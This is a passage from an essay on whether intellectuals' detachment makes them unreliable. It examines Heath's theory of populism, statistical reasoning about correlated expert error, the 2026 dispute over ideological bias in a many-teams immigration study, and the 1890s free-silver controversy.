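The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that populists choose the issues on which experts and the public are furthest apart, and he thinks common sense is usually mistaken on those issues. In *Populism Fast and Slow* (2025), he borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. The Stroop test shows how they can conflict. When the word "green" is printed in red ink, naming the colour of the ink takes effort because you have to suppress the word. Heath thinks much of modern life demands this kind of effort, and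 that populism is a revolt against the "cognitive elites" who are good at it.

Heath acknowledges that elites fall for fads and that analytical reasoning "is sometimes a poor substitute for intuitive cognition." Catholic Education Resource Center's *The Hubris of Modern Rationalism* describes a baseball coach who replaced players' customary way of doing something with a system he had reasoned out, which did far worse. But Heath argues that when some elites take up a fad, others soon attack it. Elites keep agreeing in "areas where common sense is simply wrong," because anyone who studies the evidence ends up on the same side. People who hold the common-sense view then find no allies among the educated, grow resentful, and turn to populists. On this account, intellectuals would tend to be right on the issues where they look most out of touch.

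Research on individuals gives the theory some support. An article in The Psychologist reports that people with a more analytical style of thinking were less likely to believe that one side's gain from immigration is the other's loss, and leaned towards remaining in the European Union. These are correlations, and analytical people may also differ from others in education, income and other ways.

### Why punishment seems to work

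Heath's best example is punishment. He argues that people tend to overestimate how well it works because of a statistical effect called regression to the mean. When luck affects a result, an unusually good or bad result will probably be followed by a more ordinary one. Kahneman came across this effect while telling flight instructors in the Israeli air force that praise works better than punishment. One of them objected that cadets he praised for a good manoeuvre usually did worse the next time, and cadets he shouted at for a bad one usually did better.

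Suppose a cadet's landings score 50, 70 or 90 points by luck, with equal probability, so the average is 70. The instructor shouts after every 50 and praises every 90, and neither has any effect. After a 50, the next landing is better two times out of three, never worse, and 20 points higher on average. After a 90, the next landing is worse two times out of three, never better, and 20 points lower on average. To the instructor, it looks as if shouting improves landings and praise makes them worse.

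Now suppose that praise raises the score of the next landing by 5 points and shouting lowers it by 5. The landing after a shout then averages 65, which is still 15 points better than the one that provoked the shout. The landing after praise averages 75, which is 15 points worse than the one that earned the praise. The instructor would conclude from experience that shouting helps and praise hurts, and another ten years of flying would only make him more certain.

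The same thing can happen with crime. Suppose a town usually has about 100 burglaries a year but one year has 130. The council demands longer sentences, and the next year there are 90. Residents credit the longer sentences with preventing 40 burglaries. But if similar towns also had 130 in the bad year, changed nothing and fell back to 100, then the longer sentences did reduce burglaries, but only by about 10, a quarter of what residents believe.

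Regression to the mean therefore shows that people can't judge the effect of punishment from what they see happen after it, but it doesn't show that punishment fails. Finding out whether punishment works requires a comparison with similar cases in which nobody was punished, which the instructor couldn't get by thinking harder about the cadets. According to Angry Bear's *A Review of A Review of Enlightenment 2.0* (2018), the economist Alex Tabarrok similarly criticized Heath's earlier book, *Enlightenment 2.0*, for relying too much on logic and too little on empirical investigation. The scientists in Cumbria also reasoned analytically, but they were wrong about the soil.

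### Blame, trade and rising prices

In a collective action problem, everyone does better if all hold back, but each person gains by not holding back. Suppose two villages share a lake. If both fish lightly, each earns 10 a year. If both fish heavily, each earns 4. If only one fishes heavily, it earns 12 and the other earns 2. When both fish heavily, each village can truthfully blame the other for its poor catch, since it would earn 12 if the other fished lightly. Heath points out that the intuitive response is to punish the other side, usually by refusing to hold back in return, which keeps both at 4. To do better, each village has to see that the other can make the same complaint.

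Everyday experience helps more here than Heath suggests. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, collects many cases of ordinary people solving such problems themselves. At Alanya in Turkey, fishermen listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each September, and moved one spot along every day so that everybody had a turn at the best. They knew the spots and one another, and could see at once if somebody cheated. Countries negotiating over carbon emissions lack these advantages, so Heath's point applies better to his own example, climate change.

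Intuition can also mislead people about international trade. Two countries can gain from trade even if one makes everything with less labour, though that country may seem to have no reason to buy anything from the other. Suppose a worker in the richer country makes 6 shirts or 3 radios a day, and a worker in the poorer one makes 1 shirt or 1 radio. The richer country moves one worker from radios to shirts, and makes 6 more shirts and 3 fewer radios. The poorer country moves four workers from shirts to radios, and makes 4 more radios and 4 fewer shirts. Together they now make 2 more shirts and 1 more radio a day with the same labour. Economists call this comparative advantage. But the worker who used to make radios may be unable to find work making shirts, and the calculation does not measure what happens to her, just as GDP did not measure what happened to the woman in Newcastle.

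*The Populist Revolt Against Our Cognitively Impaired Cognitive Elites* quotes a similar argument by Heath about immigration. He says immigration doesn't create unemployment, because newcomers add to both the supply of labour and the demand for it. A factory worker can see the immigrant who applied for the same job, but he can't easily see the jobs that exist in shops and on building sites because immigrants buy food and rent homes. His view of his own plant may be accurate and still be a poor guide to the whole economy. Equally, a finding about total employment doesn't show what happened to wages at his plant.

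In *The Populist Revolt Against Cognitive Elites* (2025), an essay for The Atlantic, Heath writes that shoppers see prices going up and blame whoever raised them. Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, did the same and ordered sellers to stop, threatening to have the National Guard seize their goods. But if a shop pays 10 for a bag of flour and may charge only 8, it loses 2 on every sale and soon stops stocking flour. Heath argues that inflation is really a fall in the value of money, which calls for tighter monetary policy. He blames price controls for much of the hunger and economic collapse that followed, although a steep fall in the price of oil, Venezuela's main export, also contributed.

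A Venezuelan shopper would have known that the shelves were empty before any economist abroad did, but her experience was poor evidence about what caused the shortage.

### Objections to Heath

Some of Heath's critics think crime was a bad example for him to pick. The reply that quotes him on immigration also cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who attributes America's fall in crime in the 1990s largely to more and smarter policing and to imprisonment, which kept crime-prone men off the streets and deterred others. On the police, at least, the public was right and a good many experts were wrong. The criminologist David Bayley opened his 1994 book *Police for the Future* by saying that the police do not prevent crime, and added: "Experts know it, the police know it, but the public does not know it." Later research went against him. In a 2022 study of large American cities, Aaron Chalfin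 and colleagues estimated that every ten additional officers prevent about one homicide a year.

The evidence on prison is more mixed. In 2004 the economist Steven Levitt attributed about a third of the 1990s fall in crime to the growth of the prison population, but other researchers have since estimated a much smaller share. In *Smart on Crime*, the policy scholar Mark Kleiman judged that neither toughness nor leniency had worked. He argued there and in *Thinking About Punishment* that the speed and certainty of punishment matter more than its severity.

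Kleiman helped test this idea in a randomised trial in Hawaii of a programme that jailed people on probation for a few days as soon as they failed or missed a drug test. After a year, 21 percent of those in the programme had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation. A later trial of about 1,500 people in four other places found no significant difference in arrests. Popular opinion seems to have been right that enforcement can reduce crime, but less right about long sentences.

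People may also want criminals punished for reasons that have little to do with reducing crime. In *The Outrage Heuristic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviews research on punitive damages that he did with Kahneman and others, and concludes that people are "intuitive retributivists" who care about deterrence but don't work out which penalty would deter best. If voters want long sentences because they think criminals deserve them, evidence that long sentences don't prevent crime doesn't address that reason. Sunstein's findings also give reason to doubt that slower thinking calms people down. When groups discussed a case, the damages they awarded went up, often substantially.

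The philosopher Dan Williams offers another explanation of populism, which attributes less of it to mistakes by the public. In Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he criticises people who blame social media for the backlash against elites, because they overlook "the objective gap between the cultural preferences of elites and those of many voters." If a voter wants less immigration because she likes her town as it is, she hasn't made an error that analytical reasoning or a better understanding of labour markets could correct. On a question of preference like this, elites may be out of touch without being right or wrong.

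Williams also thinks that populism appeals to people's wish for status. As (Roughly) Daily's *Status is welcome, agreeable, pleasant, & hard to obtain in the world* presents his argument, populists who celebrate common sense give less educated voters the status of knowledgeable people and take it away from experts who look down on them. If so, voters may resent experts even when the experts' answer is intuitive. Heath's account better explains why populists return to particular issues, such as crime and trade. Both causes could contribute, and neither writer has measured how much each does.

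Like Lind's remarks about professors' careers, Heath's theory explains why people hold an opinion without showing whether it is true. *Psychological Elitism* (2026), an article in *Theory and Society*, questions whether people who claim special knowledge of the hidden causes of others' judgments deserve deference, because there is rarely an agreed way to check what caused a judgment. Heath's claim that voters are rebelling against the effort of self-control depends on such knowledge, but his case on price controls doesn't, since anyone can follow the reasoning about flour.

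Heath's picture of a united elite is also open to doubt. *Economic populism all the way down* (2026), a newsletter from the American free-market foundation FEE, accepts much of what he says about populist strategy but objects that the cognitive elite is not homogeneous. This matters because Heath treats lasting agreement among educated people as a sign that the evidence left them no choice. Bayley thought that experts agreed about the police, but later evidence contradicted the view he attributed to them.

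### A year in a warehouse

In The Smart Set, Lind proposes that intellectuals spend a year or two doing ordinary work, which he writes might teach them lessons that books and seminars can't. The cases above suggest what those lessons would be.

A labour economist who worked in a warehouse would learn how much notice people get of their shifts, which safety rules they ignore to meet their targets, and what happens to someone whose child is ill. She might discover that the warehouse records its workers as part-time when most work fifty hours a week, and so come to distrust a figure she had been using. The job would probably also give her new research questions. If professors' backgrounds influence what they study, that may be the best argument for Lind's proposal.

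She would not learn whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. If her warehouse cut jobs after the minimum rose, she would need to know what happened at similar warehouses where it stayed the same, just as the residents who saw burglaries fall after the council acted needed a comparison. A year in one warehouse might balance her own career, but it is another small and unusual sample, so she could repeat the mistake that Lind accuses intellectuals of making. It could even make her overconfident, since people tend to trust what they have seen firsthand.

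She also would not learn quite what it is like to be a warehouse worker. The journalist Barbara Ehrenreich tried something close to Lind's idea around 1999, working as a waitress, hotel maid, house cleaner, nursing-home aide and Wal-Mart clerk. In *Nickel and Dimed*, she reported that even these jobs took skill and concentration, and that she could rarely earn enough from one of them to pay the rent. But she acknowledged that she was only visiting. Because she had money in the bank and could go home, she could not find out how it feels to have no other option.

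The choice of workplace would matter too. The government's scientists would have learned that sheep won't eat straw from an afternoon with a Cumbrian farmer, but not from a year working in a hotel. Interviews like Wynne's are cheaper than a compulsory year of work and can cover many more workplaces, although people leave out things they take for granted and may not confide in a professor.

Cecilia Hyunjung Mo and Katharine Conn came close to testing the remedy in 2018, in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* They studied Teach For America, a programme that sends graduates of good universities to teach in poor communities for two years. Using survey answers from more than 32,000 applicants, they compared those who had scored just above the admission threshold with those just below it. These two groups were otherwise much alike, whereas the programme's teachers as a whole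 might have cared more about poverty than rejected applicants did even before they joined. Teaching made participants more likely to attribute poverty to unfair conditions rather than to poor people's own failings, which brought their opinions closer to those of disadvantaged Americans.

Two years among people with very different lives can change what advantaged graduates believe and reduce their detachment in values. Mo and Conn did not test whether the teachers' beliefs about poverty became more accurate. To test whether Lind's proposal would improve accuracy, a university could randomly choose which of its social scientists spend a year in a warehouse, and later ask them and their colleagues to predict something checkable, such as how many workers will quit after a change in shift patterns.

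## Shared background and shared error

When experts are accused of being out of touch, their defenders often point to how many of them agree. Faisal Islam did so when he told Gove that 600 economists favoured staying in the European Union. A populist can reply that the 600 attended similar universities, read the same journals and live in similar places, so their agreement is little better evidence than one economist's opinion. The strength of this reply depends on whether the economists tend to make the same mistakes.

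The invented expert's word raised the probability of a claim from 50 to 82 percent. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same conclusion, the probability rises to about 95 percent, but it stays at 82 if the second expert always repeats the first. Two experts can agree without copying each other, because both may have noticed the same fact. The worry is *correlated error*, mistakes that members of a group tend to make together because of a shared cause.

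### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet analyzed majority votes on yes-or-no questions by independent judges who are each right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If it is below one half, the majority does worse than a single judge, and larger groups do worse still.

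Suppose 11 judges are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another. The majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such judges, it will be right about 98 percent of the time.

Now suppose that some of the judges follow one newspaper instead of thinking for themselves, and that the newspaper is also right 60 percent of the time. Each judge is as reliable as before, but the group is less reliable.

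| Judges who follow the newspaper | Chance that the majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 6 or more | 60% |

If six of the eleven judges follow the newspaper, they form a majority and the other five cannot change the result. Five followers do nearly as much damage, because they win unless all six of the others vote against them.

The judges who copy also look more convincing. If all 11 follow the newspaper, they are unanimous every time, while 11 independent judges of this quality would be unanimous less than once in 200 votes. A citizen can't tell from a unanimous vote whether the judges are all very good at the task or all relying on the same source.

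Copying can make a group more accurate. If the newspaper were right 90 percent of the time, 11 judges who followed it would also be right 90 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent they would reach by judging independently. Academic training works partly like this. It makes economists' errors more alike, but that is worthwhile if it also makes each economist much more accurate.

The theorem supports populism only if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. If 10,001 independent voters are each right 51 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right 49 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. But voters share sources too, and on some questions intuition pushes most of them toward the same wrong answer, as it does with the flight instructor's belief in shouting.

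### Averages and errors that cancel

When people estimate a quantity instead of voting, an exact identity takes the theorem's place:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

The variance is the average squared difference between the guesses and their mean. To see why the identity holds, we can split each person's error into two parts, the difference between the guess and the group's mean and the difference between that mean and the truth. When we square the sum and average over everyone, the cross terms cancel because differences from a mean always add up to zero. This leaves the variance plus the group's squared error.

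Suppose the true value is 10. Three people guess 12, 14 and 16, so their average is 14. Their squared errors are 4, 16 and 36, which average 18.7. The variance of their guesses is 2.7, and 18.7 − 2.7 = 16, which is the square of the group's error of 4. Another three people guess 4, 14 and 15, so their average is 11. Their squared errors are 36, 16 and 25, which average 25.7, worse than the first group's. But the variance of their guesses is 24.7, which leaves the group a squared error of only 1.

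The group with the more accurate combined guess had less accurate members, but one of them erred in the opposite direction from the other two, so their errors partly cancelled out. The other group guessed 12, 14 and 16, which were all too high, so their errors could not cancel out. Populists could say that a faculty of clever people from similar homes resembles this second group.

The identity doesn't imply that adding people who disagree with a group makes it more accurate. If the person who guessed 16 had guessed 40, the variance would have risen from 2.7 to 162.7, but the average would have been 22 and the group's error would have tripled. A dissenter helps when his mistakes offset the others', but many eccentric opinions are further from the truth.

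### How many judges a crowd is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much a crowd's agreement is worth when its errors are correlated. If *n* people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people with a correlation of 0.2, that is 100/20.8, or about five. For 1,000 people it is still only about five, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*, however large the crowd. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 people count as about 17. (The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide to votes.)

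Nobody knows the correlation between the errors of Islam's 600 economists. If it were 0.2, their combined judgment would have been about as informative as that of five independent economists. That is much less evidence than 600 independent economists would provide, but it still counts. The same formula applies to their opponents. Ten commentators who all rely on one dissident professor provide about as much evidence as the professor alone.

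The formula also suggests that a 601st economist with the same training adds almost nothing, while one whose mistakes have different causes adds a good deal. If a researcher for a trade union and a researcher for an employers' federation agree on what a minimum wage did to jobs, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two researchers from the same body.

### A shared lean and shared noise

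People's errors can be correlated without always going in the same direction. Economists who all use the same faulty employment survey may all be too optimistic one year and too pessimistic the next. A *common bias*, by contrast, pushes everyone the same way every time. Lind thinks professors' fondness for school is a bias of this kind.

Suppose 100 forecasters predict how many jobs a region will gain or lose in each of 50 years, and a single forecast is typically off by 10 thousand jobs. The table compares forecasters with independent errors, forecasters who share random errors, and forecasters whose random errors are independent but who all tend to forecast 5 thousand jobs too high.

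| The 100 forecasters | Typical error of their average in one year | Average of those errors over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | close to 0 |
| Errors correlated at 0.2 | 4.6 | close to 0 |
| Independent errors, all leaning 5 too high | 5.1 | about 5 |

In a single year, nobody could tell the last two groups apart. Over 50 years the difference is obvious, because the group with correlated errors overshoots about as often as it undershoots, while the biased group nearly always overshoots. Detecting a common bias therefore requires a long record on questions whose answers eventually become known.

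A known bias is easier to correct than shared noise, because a reader who knows that forecasters guess 5 too high can subtract 5. The only way to reduce shared noise is to find forecasters who use other sources. Adding more forecasters of the same kind does little to reduce either error. For example, foreign policy leaders shared a bias when they thought Americans were more isolationist than they were, and averaging the guesses of all 4,852 leaders would not have removed it.

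About half of American professors came from the richest fifth of homes, so they share at least one possible cause of error. But a shared background leads to shared mistakes only where it influences conclusions, and it presumably doesn't affect how a chemist reads a thermometer. Some experimental evidence shows that economists also share another influence, the name attached to a claim. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly varied the name shown beside each statement. The economists agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream figure, although most of them said that only the content should matter. To the extent that economists judge by names, a famous economist's opinion can lead many of them to the same mistake.

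### Seventy-one teams and one question

The best-known evidence on whether researchers' politics influence their results comes from an experiment designed for another purpose. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave many teams of social scientists the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions, health care and housing. The data came from an international survey that asks people whether their government should provide these things. Each team first reproduced a 2014 study that had found no effect, then extended the analysis however it thought best.

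The final data included results from 71 teams with 158 researchers. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and no two teams made the same main decisions or got the same numbers. Breznau and Borjas write in a City Journal essay that more than half of the models showed no clear effect, a quarter suggested that immigration reduces support, and 17 percent suggested that it increases support.

Before analysing any data, the researchers answered a question about whether their country should relax its immigration laws or make them tougher, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7 percent chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. The organisers concluded in 2022 that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, looked at their public data and thought the answers on immigration did matter. Nate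 Breznau, one of the organisers, told Dolan (2026), in *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results*, that he had expected the pattern to be a fluke. He and Borjas then analysed it together.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if at least one member chose 1 or 2. For each kind of team, the table gives the average estimated change in support for social programmes, in percentage points, when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point.

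| Teams | Number of teams | Number of models | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 575 | +1.4 |
| Moderate | 31 | 544 | −0.8 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | 134 | −1.9 |

The raw difference between pro- and anti-immigration teams is therefore 3.3 points. It runs in the direction that a sceptic would predict, but Borjas and Breznau themselves call the raw differences small. After they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skill, experience with the topic and size, the difference grew to 8.5 points, with a standard error of 3.1. (The standard error measures how far chance alone could easily move an estimate. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if it is about twice its standard error or more.)

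They traced about two-thirds of the adjusted difference to five decisions, including whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or the number arriving each year, and which countries and survey years to use. No single decision made much difference, but some combinations produced strongly negative estimates. Only anti-immigration teams used the most extreme of these, and only pro-immigration teams used the combinations at the other extreme. Other researchers in the experiment had graded each team's design without knowing the team or its results, and gave moderate teams the highest marks on average.

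More than half of the researchers had said beforehand that immigration probably reduces support for social programmes, but the teams didn't simply find what they expected. That expectation was almost unrelated to their opinions on immigration law. If anything affected their findings, it was which policy they preferred.

It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration should have wanted. A commenter on a critical blog post about the study pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. Borjas and Breznau assume that supporters of immigration would want a positive estimate, which is probably true of most sociologists, but the survey had no question about this.

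### The dispute over discipline controls

Later in 2026 the sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, they argue that the association depends on a coding error that "effectively excluded" 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. They also object that Borjas and Breznau's article measures the outcome and weights the estimates differently from the 2022 paper on the same data. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they estimated 84 models, and in 81 of them the effect of ideology was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

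In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that their critics had offered no new evidence requiring a correction and that the claim of a coding error was "simply false."

Much of the disagreement is about how to adjust for discipline, which can change the result. Suppose eight teams study the same question. Among the sociologists, three pro-immigration teams each report an estimate of 0, and one anti-immigration team reports −4. Among the political scientists, one pro-immigration team reports 8, and three anti-immigration teams each report 4. Pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams both average 2, so politics appears not to matter. But within each discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 4 points higher. The political scientists get higher estimates whatever their politics, perhaps because of how they learned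 to build models. Since more of them oppose immigration, their higher estimates raise the anti-immigration average and hide the difference.

Statisticians call this pattern suppression. A discipline control reveals the difference by, roughly, comparing teams only with others in their own discipline. But the estimate then depends on how the analyst classifies the teams. Suppose a ninth team, a pro-immigration sociologist working with a psychologist, reports −10. If the analyst gives that mixture its own category, the team has no others to be compared with, so the model attributes the −10 to the category and the estimated effect of politics stays at 4. If the analyst classifies the team as sociology because a sociologist leads it, the estimate falls to about 2.7.

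When the ninth team has its own category, it stays in the data file but has no influence on the result. This may be why the two sides disagree about what to call the problem. In an earlier abstract, Auspurg and Brüderl wrote that the four teams "were excluded," and they later added the word "effectively." Whether a category with one member is an error or a choice is partly a matter of wording. Either way, four teams whose results pointed the other way did not count towards the main result, in a study with only nine anti-immigration teams.

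There is good reason to control for discipline to some extent. Researchers learn their methods before they join an experiment, and the same training may also shape their politics, so a raw comparison could confuse the effects of training and politics. But two problems weaken the case for this control. Auspurg and Brüderl point out that suppression is rare, that it often means something is wrong with the model, and that the article doesn't explain why discipline should hide an effect of politics. And if people choose a discipline partly because of their politics, a comparison within disciplines removes some of the effect it is meant to measure.

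The 2022 analysis controlled for the teams' design decisions and found no effect of politics. Borjas and Breznau reasonably object that politics could work through those decisions. Comparing only teams that made the same decisions could therefore hide an effect of politics, just as comparing only people who exercise the same amount could hide the effect of gym membership on fitness.

Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials* show how much the difference between the two kinds of team depends on controlling for discipline. With each team weighted equally and no controls, the difference was about 5 points with a standard error of 3, which isn't significant. Controlling for discipline alone roughly doubled it. When they sorted teams by the lead researcher's discipline only, the difference was 6.8 points, with a standard error of 2.8. When they used every combination of disciplines, it was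 8.0, but this spread 71 teams over 28 categories, so it hardly addresses the criticism that some categories have too few members. Using the lead researcher's discipline answers that criticism better because there are only six broad categories.

Each side also counts how many models find a significant effect. Borjas and Breznau found one in 88 percent of 883 variations, using a looser threshold than the usual one, while Auspurg and Brüderl found one in 3 of 84. Each count is weaker evidence than it seems because its models aren't independent. The 883, for example, use the same 71 teams and many of the same choices. Which models belong in such a count is also disputed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) object in *Reply to Auspurg*, a letter from a separate argument, that researchers don't agree on which models are justified.

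In a June 2026 version of their reply, Breznau and Borjas also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may themselves be biased, noting that the two have re-examined more than ten studies and declared every one fragile. That record could be a reason for suspicion, but the critics would have the same record if they checked only studies they already doubted. It also has no bearing on whether four teams dropped out of the comparison, which anyone can check from the public data.

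In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman thinks the underlying data are noisy. He mocks the tables in which Borjas and Breznau award stars for significance at the 10 percent level and, in their reply, at the 20 percent level, though a commenter told him that stars at 10 percent are normal in economics. But he says that an estimate one standard error from zero is still some evidence about the direction of an effect, as long as nobody has selected it from among many. The difference without controls points in the direction Borjas and Breznau claim, and 81 insignificant results don't show that the effect is zero. With so few anti-immigration researchers, though, nobody can tell from these data whether the difference reflects a large effect, a small one or chance. A new experiment with more such researchers would help more than another reanalysis.

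Even on Borjas and Breznau's figures, politics explains little of the disagreement among the teams. In their preferred model, ideology and all the controls together account for about 7 percent of the variation in estimates. Most of the variation had other causes, and differences of that kind tend to cancel out when averaged, as they do in the group that guessed 4, 14 and 15. The average of all 1,253 estimates was 0.1, almost zero effect.

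The whole group's political lean matters more for that average than for any single team. Pro-immigration teams supplied 575 estimates and anti-immigration teams 134. If each side had supplied half of the 709 estimates, with the same raw averages, the overall average would have been about −0.5 instead of 0.1. That shift is small on this question, but it illustrates Breznau and Borjas's warning in City Journal that a consensus can be biased when most scientists feel strongly in the same direction.

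### Who checks the work

Scientists could catch one another's biases if those who check research don't share the politics of those who produce it. Jussim (2023), in a handbook chapter on political bias in the social sciences, argues that fields where the left far outnumbers the right are probably worse at doubting politically welcome results. Jussim guesses that the danger point is around three to one, but says there is no evidence for the exact number. Singal (2019), in *Has the liberal bias in psychology contributed to the replication crisis?*, puts the ratio of liberals to conservatives in psychology at something like 14 to 1.

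Two experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe give the worry some support. In 1975 researchers sent psychologists one of two versions of a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists had better or worse wellbeing than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had better wellbeing. In a 2022 study, Norwegian researchers rated the design of an invented study of majority and minority groups more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left.

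Economists' politics also show in their published work. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) trained a computer model on phrases in economists' academic articles and could predict the political behaviour of economists whose politics they knew. They also found that economists sort themselves into fields by political leaning. A citizen who consults ten specialists on one subject may therefore hear from people who lean the same way and are prone to the same errors, even if economists as a whole are fairly mixed.

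### Political slant and replication

If psychologists accept weak studies because they like the conclusions, studies with liberal conclusions should fail more often when repeated. Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, tested this on 194 psychology articles whose studies other teams had tried to replicate, with more than 1.3 million participants in the replications. The researchers expected different answers and chose their method of analysis in advance.

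Six doctoral students, chosen to include liberals, moderates and conservatives, read the articles' abstracts and rated the findings from liberal to conservative. A politically mixed online sample of Americans then did the same. Singal reports that the raters gave a liberal rating to the finding that white people kept their distance from black people when they feared appearing racist, and a conservative rating to the finding that students who had looked at erotic centrefolds judged other nude photographs less attractive. They rated most findings as moderate or unpolitical.

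Liberal findings replicated about as often as conservative ones, whichever group rated the slant. Slant explained less than 2 percent of the variation in whether studies replicated. Reinero and colleagues found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings of either kind replicated less often. The size of that effect is uncertain, since an early version of the paper put the reduction at 34 percent using students' ratings and 6 percent using the public's. Borjas and Breznau found a pattern that looks similar, with both ends of the political range getting lower marks than moderates, but neither pattern is strong.

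The 194 articles may not represent psychology as a whole, because they were the ones that other teams had happened to retest. The researchers acknowledged this limit, according to PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability*. The study also measured the slant of the findings, not the politics of the psychologists who produced them. Still, it is good evidence against the simple claim that liberal psychologists let bad liberal studies through.

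Replication is much weaker evidence against a shared bias than against chance or carelessness, because repeating a study also repeats any bias built into its method. Suppose psychologists measure prejudice with a questionnaire that counts any opposition to a certain welfare programme as prejudice. They will find that conservatives are more prejudiced, and so will everyone who repeats the study with the same questionnaire. To find the error, someone has to object to the questions, and a person who opposes the programme is more likely to do that.

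In Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, Reinero and Jay Van Bavel call peer review "almost perfectly engineered to root out groupthink" because several experts review each paper separately and anonymously, with no pressure from its authors or the editor. Separate review stops reviewers from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Three reviewers who never speak can all miss the same flaw in a questionnaire because they share the assumption behind it.

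### Politics is only part of detachment

All of this evidence concerns political opinion or slant, but the populist charge is broader. An opinion about immigration law reflects at most part of someone's values, and intellectuals can be detached in other ways too. Among Borjas and Breznau's 158 researchers, one who wanted tougher laws and one who wanted looser ones may have grown up in similar suburbs and know equally little about working night shifts.

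Comparing those two can reveal only errors that vary with the researchers' politics. If all 158 researchers made the same mistake because none of them had ever lived in a neighbourhood with many new immigrants, it would affect every team's estimate and would not show up as a difference between teams. So even proof that researchers' politics never change their results would not refute the unreliability claim. A large political effect would not establish the claim either, since people who live among their fellow citizens have politics too.

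Researchers could repeat the experiment to study detachment. They could ask participants about their parents' jobs, the work they did before university and where they live now, and recruit enough people from poorer homes to allow a comparison. They could also give the teams artificial data containing an effect of known size. Then they could measure how far each team's answer was from the truth, as well as from the other teams' answers, and see whether teams with varied backgrounds came closer to the truth when they pooled their estimates.

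## Six tests of who was right

In such an experiment the organisers would know the true answer in advance. Later events sometimes show who was right too, though usually late and rarely beyond dispute. In five well-known controversies, enough has happened since to compare the views of most intellectuals with those of their populist critics, and to ask whether detachment explains any error. Lind cites two of them, the gold standard and the single tax, as questions that populists got wrong. The sixth test is the record of experts who made thousands of forecasts.

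### Gold and silver

Until 1873 the United States Mint turned either gold or silver into dollars for anyone who brought it in. A coinage law that year left out silver, which in effect put the country on gold alone. Other countries were moving to gold at the same time, so demand for gold outran supply and prices fell for more than twenty years.

Falling prices hurt people in debt. Kreitner's *Money in the 1890s* (2011) gives the price of wheat as $1.40 a bushel in 1875 and 56 cents in 1894. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 in 1875 borrowed the value of about 714 bushels. To repay it in 1894, he had to sell about 1,786 bushels, plus more to cover the interest. The People's Party therefore demanded "free silver." Under this policy, the mint would again coin all the silver anyone brought to it, at the old rate of sixteen ounces of silver to one of gold, and the extra money would push prices back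 up. The party endorsed William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896, who campaigned on the same demand and lost.

Most leading economists opposed it. *Should History Change The Way We Think About Populism?* (de Bromhead and O'Rourke, 2023) describes several of them. Irving Fisher of Yale accepted that the rising value of gold hurt debtors, but thought that a farmer who signed a mortgage in dollars had taken on that risk. Frank Taussig of Harvard wrote in 1892 that "debtors as a class are suffering no hardships." Francis Amasa Walker, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned more crudely that paper money would lead to "effeminacy."

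Walker, however, was a bimetallist, meaning that he wanted both gold and silver to serve as money. Bemis's October 1896 article, *The Question of the Free Coinage of Silver*, quotes him as a bimetallist "to the very center of my being." He objected to the United States trying it without other countries. Kreitner finds that Walker's account of the harm from falling prices closely matched that of E. Benjamin Andrews, the president of Brown University and one of the few prominent academics who supported free silver.

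Andrews also had a good answer to the main argument for leaving money alone. Defenders of gold said prices were falling because machines and railroads had made goods cheaper to produce. Andrews replied that production costs had fallen just as fast between 1850 and 1870, when prices rose, so cheaper production couldn't be the whole explanation. De Bromhead and O'Rourke think economists today would side with him.

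In 1897 Brown's trustees asked the university's president, Andrews, to stop advocating silver in public, because they feared offending wealthy donors. He resigned, professors protested, and the trustees had to refuse his resignation. Brown University's *The University College* ranks the affair among the century's major crises of academic freedom. This episode makes any count of professors' opinions in the 1890s less informative, since some who doubted the gold standard may have kept quiet.

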